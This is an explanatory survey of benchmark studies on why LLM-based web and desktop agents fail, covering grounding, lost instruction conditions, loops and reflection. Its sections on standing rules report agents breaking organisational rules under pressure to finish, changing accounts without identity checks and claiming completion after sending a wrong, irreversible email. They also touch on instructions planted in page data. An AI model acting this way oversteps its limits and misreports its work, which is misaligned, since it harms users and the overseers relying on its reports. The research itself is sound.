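In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave models plans for 104 tasks on live websites. They derived the plans from expert annotations, with about three subgoals each, such as opening the page where the shop sells gift cards. With these plans, GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%. Aghzal and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was low-level execution, the conversion of subgoals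 into clicks and keystrokes. The models received only text, so the result is weak evidence about controllers that see the screen.

The same study compared two ways of naming an element. When GPT-5-nano wrote the action and its target as free text, 34% of its actions were invalid, mostly because they referred to elements that didn't exist. When it chose from a numbered list of valid actions, only 2% were invalid. But the study also found that a model given such a list tended to pick an arbitrary item when it was unsure. The list therefore replaced some invalid actions, which the harness could catch, with wrong clicks it couldn't detect.

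| Test | What the researchers supplied | What the model still had to do | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | A person to find the element described | Decide on the next action | 62–65% of steps |
| Shlomov and colleagues, grounding | The operation and the element's name | Find the element | 90% of steps |
| Shlomov and colleagues, planning | Steps whose element the model could find by name | Choose the next element and give its number | 47–49% of steps |
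| Aghzal and colleagues | A plan of about three subgoals | Choose and perform every action | 36% of tasks |

The dispute is partly about terminology. Shlomov and colleagues call choosing the next element planning, while Aghzal and colleagues count most such choices as execution, because each subgoal in the human plans takes two or three actions. Their conclusions are compatible, since both found that models often choose the wrong next action on the page.

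Zheng and colleagues disagree with Shlomov and colleagues about how often a model that means the right element selects it. In SeeAct, the step success rate with multiple choice was between 50% and 68% of the rate with human grounding. The corresponding figure from Shlomov and colleagues is 90%. Their newer model, exact names and removal of duplicates all favored the higher figure, but neither study varied these factors one at a time. GPT-4V with human grounding completed 51.1% of SeeAct's live tasks, so Shlomov and colleagues go too far when they write that current models could not act as web agents even with perfect grounding.

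The evidence that execution is the main problem is also incomplete. Aghzal and colleagues gave the models good plans, but they did not test the models' own plans with good execution, which would have shown how much those plans lowered performance. Still, GPT-5-nano's plans in ordinary language left out only 4.2% of the steps in the human plans, so it rarely missed a subgoal altogether. The desktop tasks of Zhou, Zhang and colleagues add further support, since written procedures raised GPT-5.4's success rate by only half a point, although that model was much stronger and worked from screenshots.

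### Scoring SeeAct stage by stage

Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025) measured intention and grounding within the same attempts in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*. They ran a modified SeeAct with six models on 90 Mind2Web tasks and scored each stage. They split every page into sections and prompted the model separately for each one, so the model could return actions for several sections. The original SeeAct took the first usable answer. Röder and colleagues also tried asking a model to choose among the answers.

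| Model | Meant the recorded element | Grounded the action correctly | Final action: first usable answer | Final action: model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 62.9% | 48.8% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.2% | 52.1% | 28.8% | 33.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.6% | 49.3% | 24.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.6% | 52.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.2% | 52.9% | 35.7% | 38.6% |
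| InternVL2 | 54.2% | 49.9% | 18.0% | 26.5% |

The largest loss came at the start, when the model decided what to do. Grounding lowered the score by only 3 to 7 more points. Taking the first usable answer lowered it by a further 14 to 32, and letting a model choose instead recovered 3 to 12 of those points. The loss from taking the first usable answer comes from the way the harness divides the page. It probably also explains part of the original gap between multiple choice and human grounding, because a human annotator did not have to reconcile answers from different groups of candidates.

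Röder and colleagues then listed the candidates in the prompt before the model chose its action. This improved grounding for all six models, but final accuracy stayed about the same or fell for most of them. Given the list, the model chose something to click in nearly every section, which raised the average number of usable actions per page from 2.5 to 3.9. The final choice was right 73.1% of the time when there were two usable actions and 56.0% when there were four.

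The small grounding losses are uncertain because the researchers used a trained classifier to decide which element a description referred to, and it was right 86% of the time. The figure for any stage could well be off by a few points.

They also classified Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors on new websites by hand. The largest group, 39.2%, consisted of reasonable actions that differed from the recording, such as opening the Nike brand page instead of the "Shoes" category to buy Nike shoes. Another 11.4% were filters applied in a different order, and 7.6% were suspected faults in the dataset. The rest were reasoning errors (21.5%) and duplicate elements that the model could not tell apart (20.3%). These percentages are consistent with a total of 79 errors, including 17 reasoning errors and 16 duplicates. Planning and grounding therefore caused about equal numbers of this model's real mistakes, and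 strict scoring produced more recorded errors than the two combined.

### Pointing by coordinates

A model that replies with coordinates has no labels to mix up and can tell identical buttons apart by their positions, but it has to judge those positions accurately. Tests of this ability give the model a screenshot and a short instruction that names or describes one control. The answer is correct if the point the model returns falls within the control's box. If the model returns a box, the scorer uses the center of that box. Because the instruction already specifies the control, these tests measure grounding and leave out most intention errors.

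ScreenSpot, from 2024, is the best-known collection. According to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025), it has 1,272 instructions for more than 600 screenshots of phones, websites and desktop programs, and a second version, ScreenSpot-v2, corrects faulty labels. GPT-4V, which dates from before interface training became common, did very badly on the original. On websites, it scored 9.2% for controls with text and 8.8% for icons, according to Wizwand's collected results (*GUI Grounding on ScreenSpot Web V1*). It did somewhat better on desktop programs, with 20.2% and 11.8% (*GUI Grounding on ScreenSpot Desktop V1*), and on phones, with 22.6% and 24.5% (*GUI Grounding on ScreenSpot Mobile V1*). GPT-4V could describe the right button but seldom say where it was, which helps explain why the controllers of 2024 relied on lists and numbered boxes.

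Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) built *ScreenSpot-Pro*, a much harder test than ScreenSpot. They asked people with at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD to capture full screens during their normal work and mark a control on each. The test has 1,581 instructions from 23 applications and three operating systems. The average target covers 0.07% of the image, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot, whose images are often cropped. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, those shares correspond to squares about 38 and 204 pixels wide.

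The best model in that study, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 18.9% of the targets, even though its developers had trained it specifically for grounding. Image size was one reason. UGround, another model trained for grounding, accepted images of at most 1344 by 1344 pixels, so the harness had to shrink large screenshots, which made small controls even smaller.

Cropping made a large difference without any further training. In the simplest version, the harness crops the image to the area around the model's first guess and prompts the model again. This raised OS-Atlas-7B to 40.2%, according to a comparison in *MHVF* (2026). ScreenSeekeR, a more elaborate method by Li, Meng and colleagues, reached 48.1%. It uses GPT-4o to predict where a control is likely to be, for instance that a "new" button is probably near "delete", and then searches those areas. The simple version achieved most of the gain by looking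 again at the same spot, so the first guess must often have been close.

General models have since overtaken the specialists of early 2025. The table shows ScreenSpot-Pro scores without cropping or other tools.

| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | Grounding specialist | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | General | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 76.9% |
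| Claude Fable 5 | General | 87.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 92.7% |

The score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B comes from *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), and the last three scores come from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The leading models now receive some interface training, so the rise in scores does not show how well a chat model can point without it.

*Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) raised the figure for Qwen3-VL to 68.7% with a method for examining parts of the screen more closely. With the same method, Qwen3-VL scored above 90% on both older ScreenSpot tests. Icons remained difficult because they have no text to match against the instruction. The method raised accuracy on icons from 14.1% to 40.6% in engineering programs and from 35.8% to 67.9% in office programs.

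If each action succeeded 92.7% of the time, all eight actions on elements in the notebook order would succeed only 55% of the time. However, the shop's buttons are much larger than ScreenSpot-Pro's targets.

Newer tests cover conditions that a fixed set of clean screenshots leaves out. *GlassGround* (2026) lists several, including WinDeskGround, in which other windows hide part of the screen, GUI-Perturbed, which varies the layout and the wording of the instruction, and IGG, in which targets appear only after an interaction. The "Office" address in the notebook shop's menu is such a target, because the controller has to open the menu before it can point at the address.

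## How parts of the instruction get lost

A controller can hit every control it aims at and still send the notebooks to the wrong address because it never opens the address menu. The lost parts of an instruction fall into four kinds.

| Kind of loss | In the notebook order |
|---|---|
| Wrong value or filter | The controller filters the results for A4, or leaves the quantity at 1 |
| Skipped sub-task | It never opens the address menu |
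| Broken prohibition or standing rule | It leaves the newsletter box ticked |
| Wrong answer format | The customer wants only the order number back, and the controller sends a paragraph |

A standing rule, such as asking before spending more than £50, applies to every task that a person or company hands over. Some limits hold even when nobody writes them down. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky steps by agents, gives the example of an agent that books one of three hotels a user asked it to compare. The user never wrote "do not book", but a request to compare hotels doesn't authorize paying for one.

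Small lapses add up across conditions just as they do across steps. If a controller met each condition 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would meet all six of the order's conditions only 53% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar gap on the 184 computer tasks of *MyPCBench* (2026), where it had a checklist score of 81.8% but completed only 55.4% of the tasks perfectly.

### Lost conditions on websites

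*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) documents many such errors from recent models. It has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted websites that imitate services such as Slack, Dropbox and Google Flights. Of these, 96 involve more than one site and 79 depend on audio or video. The harness resets the sites before each task and allows 50 browser actions.

Each task has a short list of criteria, some about necessary steps and some about the final state or answer. A task counts as a success only if every criterion is met. Programs check the criteria they can, and a language model judges the rest. In a test on 300 attempts, the model's judgments matched people's on 89.5% of criteria.

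Kerboua and colleagues ran eight configurations in a plain harness, which gives the model the accessibility tree and a screenshot with numbered boxes, then prompts it for one action at a time. They ran five more in coding agents with browser tools. The table shows the best of each group and a few others.

| Harness | Model | One site | Several sites | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.4% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
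| Plain | Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.8% | 9.4% | 25.3% |
| Plain | Gemma 4 31B | 38.2% | 13.5% | 30.3% |
| Plain | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with direct audio and video | 35.8% | 18.8% | 30.3% |
| OpenCode | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.9% | 37.5% | 48.0% |
| OpenCode | Kimi 3.1 Pro | 66.2% | 49.0% | 60.7% |
| Codex | GPT 6.1 Sol | 67.2% | 52.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.7% | 55.2% | 62.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 30% in the plain harness and 48% in OpenCode, so the harness again accounts for a good part of the score. The coding agents could also search a page for text, write files and hand parts of a task to subagents.

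In the clearest case of a wrong filter, an agent using Metabase, a program for exploring business data, was asked for a table of product ratings in the category Electronics and built one for the category Gadget. The table would look correct to someone who hadn't read the instruction. In another task, Qwen 3.6 27B had to email bob@techcorp.local that a music subscription cost C$11.99 a month. It sent the right kind of message, which it could not take back, but addressed it to bob@example.com and gave the price as $9.99. It then reported that it had finished.

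Skipped sub-tasks were common in the examples too. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to read a support ticket and write a summary in Notion, a note-taking program, but it spent all 50 actions in the ticketing program and never opened Notion. Qwen 3.6 27B added only one of the two required songs to a playlist and stopped after seven actions. Kimi 3.1 Pro gathered the details for a sales order from two other programs and filled in the form, but ran out of steps with the page still marked "Not Saved".

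Two Gemma models opened a sales deal that showed both the closing date and the status needed for the answer, but ended the attempt without sending either to the user.

The coding agents failed 633 of their 1,500 attempts, and 375 of these failures (59.2%) earned partial credit. Only 92 had reached the step limit. In the plain harness, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the limit in 155 of its 224 failures. A higher step limit would therefore probably help the plain harness more than the coding agents, which usually stopped before reaching it. Kerboua and colleagues give examples of each kind of error but don't count them, so the study can't show how often a task fails because of a wrong filter rather than a skipped step.

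*OpenWebRL* (2026) reviewed 100 failed attempts on live websites by hand, a small sample that gives a rough idea of the causes. Page-loading failures and blocked access caused 51. The next largest group was failures in planning and keeping track of conditions, especially in shopping tasks, where an agent would meet most of the requirements, such as price, color, rating and size, but overlook one or more. These agents had been trained to use interfaces, which evidently did not eliminate the problem.

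Many tasks in *GTA* (2026) require combining information from several pages or sites, and in 90 of 100 failed tasks the agent never reached all the pages it needed. The two reviews differ because a shopping task sets many conditions on one product, while a research task requires visiting many pages.

### Lost conditions in desktop programs

In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues studied commands that eight blind people gave during their own work. The participants used an assistant called OLLA on their Windows computers for three weeks. OLLA works with a screen reader and passes each command to a chat model that operates the program. The participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 programs, most often Word and Excel.

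GPT-5 carried out the commands during the study, and the researchers later repeated all of them with four other models in freshly opened programs. Four annotators first did each task to find the necessary steps, then labeled every attempt. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 48.5%, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use 43.9%, UI-TARS 39.8% and Qwen3-VL 37.9%. The gap between the first two could be due to chance, and newer models have since overtaken all five.

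GPT-5 partly completed another 431 commands, finishing 68.3% of the necessary steps on average. In 89 of these (20.6%), it lost one of the user's conditions. The five models together did so in 481 of 2,148 partly completed commands (22.4%).

One user asked for a footer with the page number centered. The agent inserted the number but aligned it to the right. When asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, agents sometimes changed only the font. A sighted user would probably notice both mistakes at a glance, but a blind user may have to check the formatting deliberately.

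The annotators used a separate label for agents that chose a common option instead of the one requested. One user wanted a 3D pie chart, and the agent picked the first pie chart in the menu, although the menu also showed the 3D version. Here are the labels for GPT-5's 597 failed attempts, excluding problems with ending the task.

| What went wrong | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Action did not match the controls on the screen | 147 | 24.6% |
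| Did not find a control behind a menu or dialog | 128 | 21.4% |
| Followed a familiar procedure that did not fit the program | 102 | 17.1% |
| Lost a condition after partial progress | 89 | 14.9% |
| Chose a default over the stated condition | 68 | 11.4% |
| Lost track of earlier context | 61 | 10.2% |
| Did not coordinate two programs | 44 | 7.4% |
| Got a formula, range or order wrong | 35 | 5.9% |

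Lost conditions and default choices together affected between 89 and 157 attempts, or 15% to 26% of the failures. The total is a range because an attempt could have several labels. The upper figure is about the same as the count for actions that did not match the screen.

These commands were short, and OLLA included the user's command in the prompt at every step, so the word "centered" was in the prompt when the model chose to right-align the page number. The error therefore cannot be due to a long instruction or to one that was missing from the prompt.

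When a user asked the agent to create a new Excel sheet and then return to the previous tab, it created the sheet but could no longer identify which tab had been active. The harness limited the history of earlier steps, which may explain some of the lost context.

The success rates cover only the commands that participants chose to give. Some participants avoided tasks involving banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped trying kinds of task that had failed repeatedly. Giving up on those failed tasks probably made the success rates higher than they would have been if participants had tried everything they wanted done.

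### Standing rules

Ordinary success rates can hide broken rules. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, measured the difference on 375 tasks in a software-development site, a shop's back office and a program for customer records. They attached 3,057 rules to these tasks, about eight per task. The rules tell the agent to ask before deleting a record, for example, to stay out of certain pages or not to invent missing data. For each task, the score is

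*CuP* = *C* × 1[*V* = 0]

where *C* is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't, *V* is the number of rule violations, and the bracket equals 1 only when there were none. *CuP* stands for "completion under policy".

Three agents, all using GPT-4o, completed 24.3% of the tasks on average. When Levy and colleagues excluded the attempts that broke a rule, the rate fell to 15.0%, so about 38% of the apparent successes involved a violation. Both figures overstate the agents' reliability, since a task counted if any of three attempts succeeded. The agents completed only 2% to 5% of tasks within the rules on all three attempts.

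The share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule fell from 18.2% for tasks with one rule to 7.1% for those with the most. A similar fall would occur if agents were equally likely to follow each rule however many there were, because each added rule is another chance to fail. Levy and colleagues inferred instead that agents lack a good way of handling several rules at once. The share of tasks completed, whether or not agents broke rules, hardly changed with the number of rules. If it stayed near 24.3%, agents followed the rule in about 75% of completed one-rule tasks. At that rate, they would follow all of five independent rules in 24% of completed tasks, or about 6% of all tasks.

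About 70% of the violations were failures to ask for consent or to stick to the given data and actions. The consent figure may be somewhat too high because the checking program compared the agent's question with a set wording, so an agent that asked in quite different words could still fail.

Newer models do much better when the rules are clear. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether agents ask before acting when they should, gave GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 a structured written policy. Neither model made an unauthorized attempt, and both completed every permitted case. GPT-4o's 38% is therefore a poor guide to how often current models break clearly written rules.

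However, companies often keep their rules in a handbook and don't repeat them with every task. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested whether this matters, using 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent cannot both finish the task and keep the rule. In one, the agent has to make a payment that has only one of the two required signatures. Each scenario has a version where the user states the rule in the instruction and another where the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to. The versions are otherwise the same, and the user has no authority to waive the rule in either. The agents worked through a command line and office tools, without a graphical interface.

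Across 12 open-weight models, agents broke the rule in an average of 4.7% of runs when the user stated it and 32.2% when it was in the document. When the harness also told the agent to see the task through and sent it back to work if it stopped early, these rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. Without this added pressure, six models broke the rule in the document in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in 0.5% to 6.2%.

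On this evidence, a customer who wants no newsletters would do better to say so in the order than to rely on a preferences file that the controller can open. This matters much more for some models than for others.

Outcome scores can also hide differences in how models work. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) compared records of customer-service agents with similar overall scores. One model changed customers' accounts seven times without the required identity check, and the others never did.

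### Other text on the page

A model operating software reads the user's instruction alongside everything on the screen. Suppose a notebook shop's website opens a pop-up that reads "Join our newsletter for 10% off". This is phrased as an instruction, but it doesn't come from the user. The model has to decide which instructions to follow, and it can't just ignore the page, because the page also contains prices, error messages and delivery terms.

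Levy and colleagues set a fixed order of authority for their benchmark. The organization's rules come first, then the user's general preferences, then the instruction for the task. If the organization requires private code repositories and the user asks for a public one, the agent should keep it private. Instructions that an outsider has placed in a data field, such as a person's job title, have no authority. But a maintenance notice contains information the user needs, so the agent should report it and stop.

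The three GPT-4o agents had some trouble with such conflicts. To see which rules accounted for the gap between all completed tasks and those completed within the rules, Levy and colleagues removed one group of rules at a time from the scoring. Consent and strict execution mattered most, followed by security and the order of authority. Rules about off-limits pages mattered little. The security group covers both embedded instructions and the handling of private data, so this analysis doesn't separately measure how often agents obeyed text from an outsider.

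Pop-ups can also cause errors even when they contain no instructions. Kodandaram and colleagues saw agents lose their place when returning to a task after a pop-up or secondary window. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, describe an agent that encountered a slow page and a temporary banner. It assumed it had reached one person's profile while the screen still showed another's, and it continued working on the wrong profile.

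Lee and colleagues had a more direct test of whether models can tell who is speaking. Their automated reminders to continue appeared in the user's part of the prompt, with a label saying they did not come from the user. They used a language model to examine a sample of the violations. In 91 of the sampled runs, the agent had received such a reminder, but it treated the reminder as the user's permission in only 4 of those.

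The models could therefore usually tell the sources apart, but they still gave a genuine rule in a company document less weight than the same rule from the user. Some distrust of text from the environment helps a controller ignore the newsletter pop-up, but if applied too broadly, it may also lead the controller to disregard a rule that the user's employer really has set. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the preference for the user's own words could have other causes.

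### Noted, forgotten or overridden

A model that was supposed to leave a newsletter box unticked may submit the order with it ticked for at least four reasons. It may have missed this condition, noted it but lost it later, or dropped it because the site made it hard to meet. The instruction may also have been unclear.

For rules in documents, Lee and colleagues largely ruled out the first explanation. In 98.3% of the violations under pressure to finish, the rule had appeared in the agent's input before it first used a work tool. A model can still miss a rule in its input, so they also examined the reasoning in a sample of 98 violations. In 87 of them (89%), the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. We don't have comparable evidence for the page number and the pie chart. The word "centered" was in the prompt, but Kodandaram and colleagues did not report how often the agent mentioned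 a condition before losing it.

The best evidence for forgetting comes from long tasks. Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They made tasks longer in stages, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. A language model labeled the failures by type and could give an attempt more than one label. Forgotten conditions and planning errors came to dominate as the tasks grew longer.

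The labels are less certain than the trend, because similar outcomes can have different causes. One user told an agent not to invent personal information, but the agent filled in a contact form with a made-up name and email address. Wang and colleagues classed this as a false assumption, reasoning that the agent had treated placeholder details as acceptable. Another agent, asked to find the answer with the most votes, left the page sorted by "New" and cited an answer with few votes, which they classed as a planning error. Someone who saw only the final form or answer could attribute either failure to forgetting the instruction.

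Reminders can help show whether a model has forgotten a rule or is overriding it, since repeating a forgotten rule should help. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested this with the rules that open-source software projects set for AI contributions. A general reminder, a quotation of the rule or one round of feedback raised compliance with rules about disclosure and verification to between 77% and 100%. None of the three did the same for rules that required the agent to refuse the work or hand it over to a person. Unlike disclosing its involvement, refusing the job prevents the agent from finishing it.

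This difference fits the third explanation, that models drop a condition when it keeps them from reaching the goal. In the violations Lee and colleagues sampled, agents under pressure to finish gave the user's goal as their reason for the violation in 83% of cases. Often the normal route was blocked, and the agent used an emergency option even though the situation did not meet its conditions. In one case, the agent had just noted that the option was meant for payments returned by a bank.

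But Lee and colleagues designed every scenario so that keeping the rule meant leaving the task unfinished. Most conditions in the notebook order can be met without giving up the task. Clearing the newsletter box takes one click, and centering a page number is no harder than aligning it to the right. Overriding would be a more likely explanation if the only blue A5 notebooks cost £5.40 and the controller bought them anyway. For conditions that are easy to meet, inattention or a tendency to go with the default seems more plausible, though nobody has run the equivalent experiment on them.

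Sometimes an agent appears to have lost part of an instruction when the fault is in the instruction or the test. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviews 229 WebArena tasks that three agents had all failed, and finds that about 134 had a fault in the task or its checking. Of these, 75 had annotation errors, including ambiguous descriptions, and 59 had evaluation problems. In some of those 59, the checker required an exact match although the task never told the agent to return only the answer. An agent that replied "The order number is 1042" would fail where "1042" would pass, even though it had been given no format instruction to lose.

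According to *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026), agents tend to carry on when an instruction contradicts itself or what is on the screen. The paper tests a remedy that makes the agent check for these conflicts before it acts and steers it toward stopping if it finds one. This significantly improved results for five agents without harming their performance on normal tasks. At least some of the failures therefore came from not checking, since the same agents could recognize a conflict when made to look for one.

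### The same mistakes by people

People lose parts of instructions too. Zhou and colleagues gave five computer science graduate students 170 WebArena tasks, one from each of 170 templates. The students completed 78.24%, which leaves 37 failures. Half of these were misread intents, incomplete answers or partial executions. For example, one student gave the travel distance instead of the travel time, and another gave a customer's name without the email address. In the remaining failures, the students' actions were further from what the task required.

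The performance gap between people and models is smaller on tedious tasks. *WebChoreArena* contains long chores that involve counting, comparing and remembering many items. Eight students got 50.2% of a sample right, and the best GPT-5 agent got 48.3% of the full set right. *WebChoreArena* attributes the students' errors to oversights such as missed instructions and miscounting, and reports no sign that the tasks were unsolvable.

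A missed condition therefore does not prove a defect unique to chat models. Like a controller, the students were also carrying out instructions that somebody else had written. Customers who order their own notebooks are less likely to forget the office address, because they know where they want the parcel to go.

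## How the model reacts when an action has no effect

In the earlier example, the notebook shop ignores a click on "Add to basket" until the customer chooses ruled or plain paper. A careful controller would predict that the click will change the basket counter from 0 to 2, then check the new screen against that prediction. If the counter still showed 0, the controller would record that the basket is empty, look for the reason, find the paper menu and pick an option.

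In a basic harness, the model has to detect that an action had no effect and choose another in its next reply. If the action was a click, the harness returns no error message because it executed the click correctly. It sends only a new observation that looks just like the last one. The model may fail to detect that nothing changed, record the intended result as if it had happened, or detect the failure but fail to produce an alternative.

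An unchanged screen can also mean that the page is slow. *GUITester* (2026), which uses agents to look for software defects, describes two agents that kept repeating the same action on unresponsive controls until the harness ended the attempt. They could not tell a delayed effect from no effect. Waiting once is reasonable, and if the screen is still unchanged afterwards, that is much stronger evidence of a problem than the first unchanged screen.

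Sometimes the harness undoes the action. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes an agent that opened a dropdown menu, which closed when the harness took the next screenshot. The agent saw a closed menu and opened it again, repeating this indefinitely. Each click was sensible given the screenshot, and only a record of the previous attempts could have revealed the problem.

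### Kinds of loop

Repeated actions that have no effect are easiest to spot when they are identical. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, reports a run in which the open-weight model Qwen3.5 made 38 identical swipes in a row. A rule that flags three or more identical consecutive actions caught 60 of the model's 119 failures in runs with text descriptions of the screen. The researchers did not apply the rule to the leading models because they could not reliably distinguish loops from continued effort without human review.

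The rule would also miss a loop that alternates between actions. In *MatToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on materials science software, an agent had to open a file in a particular folder. It alternated between clicking a shortcut and a neighboring folder until it ran out of steps, and never entered the right folder. The screens at steps 45 and 49 were identical, so comparing screens would have revealed the loop. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) gives reviewers separate labels for exact repetition, clicks that change nothing, scrolling back and forth, repeated searches and navigation loops.

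Repeating actions that have no effect is the largest category of failure in the audit *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). One likely reason is that a failed action leaves the model's input almost unchanged. If the harness passes on only the latest action or two, the input at the tenth attempt is much like the input at the second, and the model is likely to give the same reply.

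### When the harness removes the evidence

*FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan et al., 2025) shortened the accessibility tree to save money. At each step, a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, read the tree and the task and selected the relevant lines. The harness removed the rest and gave the shortened tree to the main model, GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This cut the trees by about half on WorkArena's ServiceNow tasks. Success fell by about 2 points with GPT-4.1 and 4 points with Claude.

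Kerboua and colleagues examined the tasks that the main model had completed with the full tree but failed with the shortened one, which numbered 15 for GPT-4.1 and 18 for Claude. The most common failure was what they call a loop trap, in which the agent repeats a sequence of clicks, waits and scrolls until it reaches the 15-step limit. They report loop traps in 10 of the 18 Claude cases and roughly 9 of the 15 GPT-4.1 cases, although their own list labels only 7 of the GPT-4.1 cases that way.

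In one attempt to order an iPad mini, 11 of the agent's 15 actions were repeats. It kept scrolling, looking for the color and storage options, which appear only after a click on "Preview". The small model that shortened the page had kept the product listing but removed that button. The researchers say the shortened pages also lacked the cues that would have shown the agent that nothing had changed. With the full page, the same main models got out of such situations in three to nine steps on average.

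Another of their tests fits this explanation. GPT-4.1's success rate was 53.9% when the harness removed the irrelevant text but kept each element's number and type, 51.5% when it removed everything irrelevant, and 53.6% with the full tree. But these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The failure analysis cannot show how often agents loop in general, because it excludes every task the agent also failed with the full page. Some of the selected failures may also be due to chance. With GPT-4.1, shortening the tree reduced the number of successes by only about seven in 330 attempts. Since 15 attempts changed from success to failure, about eight must have changed from failure to success.

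### Intentions recorded as results

A harness usually keeps a history of what the model wrote at each step. After the failed click, this history might include "Add two notebooks to the basket", followed by the click command. If the harness has dropped the old screenshot, nothing in the history shows whether the click worked. A few steps later, the model may read this and assume the notebooks are in the basket, then look for the checkout.

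*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a second model, called a critic. After each action, the critic compares the screenshots from before and after and updates a short summary of what the agent has achieved. For example, it might record that the agent opened the Downloads folder and found a subfolder empty. For the notebook order, such a summary should show that the basket is still empty, whatever the controller meant to do.

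Giving a model more history does not always help. Kerboua and colleagues gave their line-selecting model the main agent's earlier actions and reasoning, and success fell from 51.5% to 50.0% on WorkArena and from 52.6% to 45.6% on 114 forum tasks. The samples are too small to show that the history did harm, but it clearly did not bring the expected improvement. The researchers suspect that the main model's long reasoning confused the smaller line-selecting model.

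### Adding screenshots from earlier tasks

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more screenshots help a model understand its situation. It used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 316 OSWorld desktop tasks with a limit of 50 steps. At every step, the model received the current screenshot and up to three earlier screenshots with their actions. The researchers then added screenshots from a library of recordings of other tasks, which showed how somebody had handled a similar situation. The experiment therefore does not test a longer memory of the current attempt.

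A language model sorted the failures into four types and could assign several to one task. A cognitive failure is a wrong decision about the goal, the next step or whether an earlier action worked. Visual state misunderstanding means misreading the screen, such as believing that a closed menu is open. Hidden operation blindness means failing to find an operation behind a menu, shortcut or dialog. A grounding error is a click that misses the correctly chosen target.

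| What the model received | Tasks completed | Cognitive | Misread screen | Hidden operation | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added screenshots | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| Cropped, better selected, with recovery examples | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

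Adding full screenshots made the model somewhat better at judging its situation but worse at finding hidden operations and hitting targets. In one task, it had to add a "dissolve" transition to a slide. Without added screenshots, it looked in the wrong menu. With a full screenshot from a similar task, it chose the right icon in the sidebar but clicked in the wrong place. With a crop showing mainly the relevant part of the sidebar, it clicked correctly.

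The last version also checks each proposed action for signs of an earlier mistake. If it finds any, it blocks the action and shows the model examples of recovering from similar mistakes. In one task, the agent had to play an online video in the media player VLC. It opened the right dialog, missed the "Play" button and concluded that it had finished. The recovery examples led it to reopen the dialog with a keyboard shortcut, and it completed the task.

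The last version more than halved the share of tasks with misread screens but raised success by only 1.4 points over cropping alone. Most failed tasks were labeled with several mistakes, and correcting one doesn't complete a task that still contains another. The agent completed one of 50 sampled web tasks (2%) whether it used no added screenshots, full ones or the last version.

### Structured reflection

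A different approach is to ask the model what it did wrong and let it try again. Simply adding its self-criticism to the next prompt worked poorly in early tests by Li and colleagues, whose 2023 agent was introduced above as an early example of "zero-shot" control. The model could repeat the mistake it had just identified, fail to get back to the point where the correction applied, or bounce between wrong actions from earlier trials. They therefore had the harness manage the corrections, in these steps:

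1. The model plans all the actions it can take on the current screen, and the harness executes them in order. It repeats this on each new screen.
2. If the trial goes wrong, the harness tells the model how. It distinguishes several outcomes, including returning to an earlier screen, an action that changed nothing and an action that it could not execute. It detects the first two by comparing the pages' HTML.
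3. The model reviews the trajectory, names the earliest wrong action and suggests a replacement.
4. The harness stores the replacement under that step's number. If an earlier replacement for the same step has also failed, the harness blocks the failed click. It then erases any corrections for later steps, because they belonged to a path that the agent is leaving.
5. A new trial starts from the beginning. The harness repeats the actions before the mistake, carries out the replacement, and lets the model plan from the resulting screen.

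The harness blocks a click by removing the element's number from the page description but leaving its text, so the model can still read the button but cannot refer to it. In the notebook shop, the first trial would end with a message that the last action had changed nothing. In a good reflection, the model would decide to choose ruled paper instead of clicking "Add to basket".

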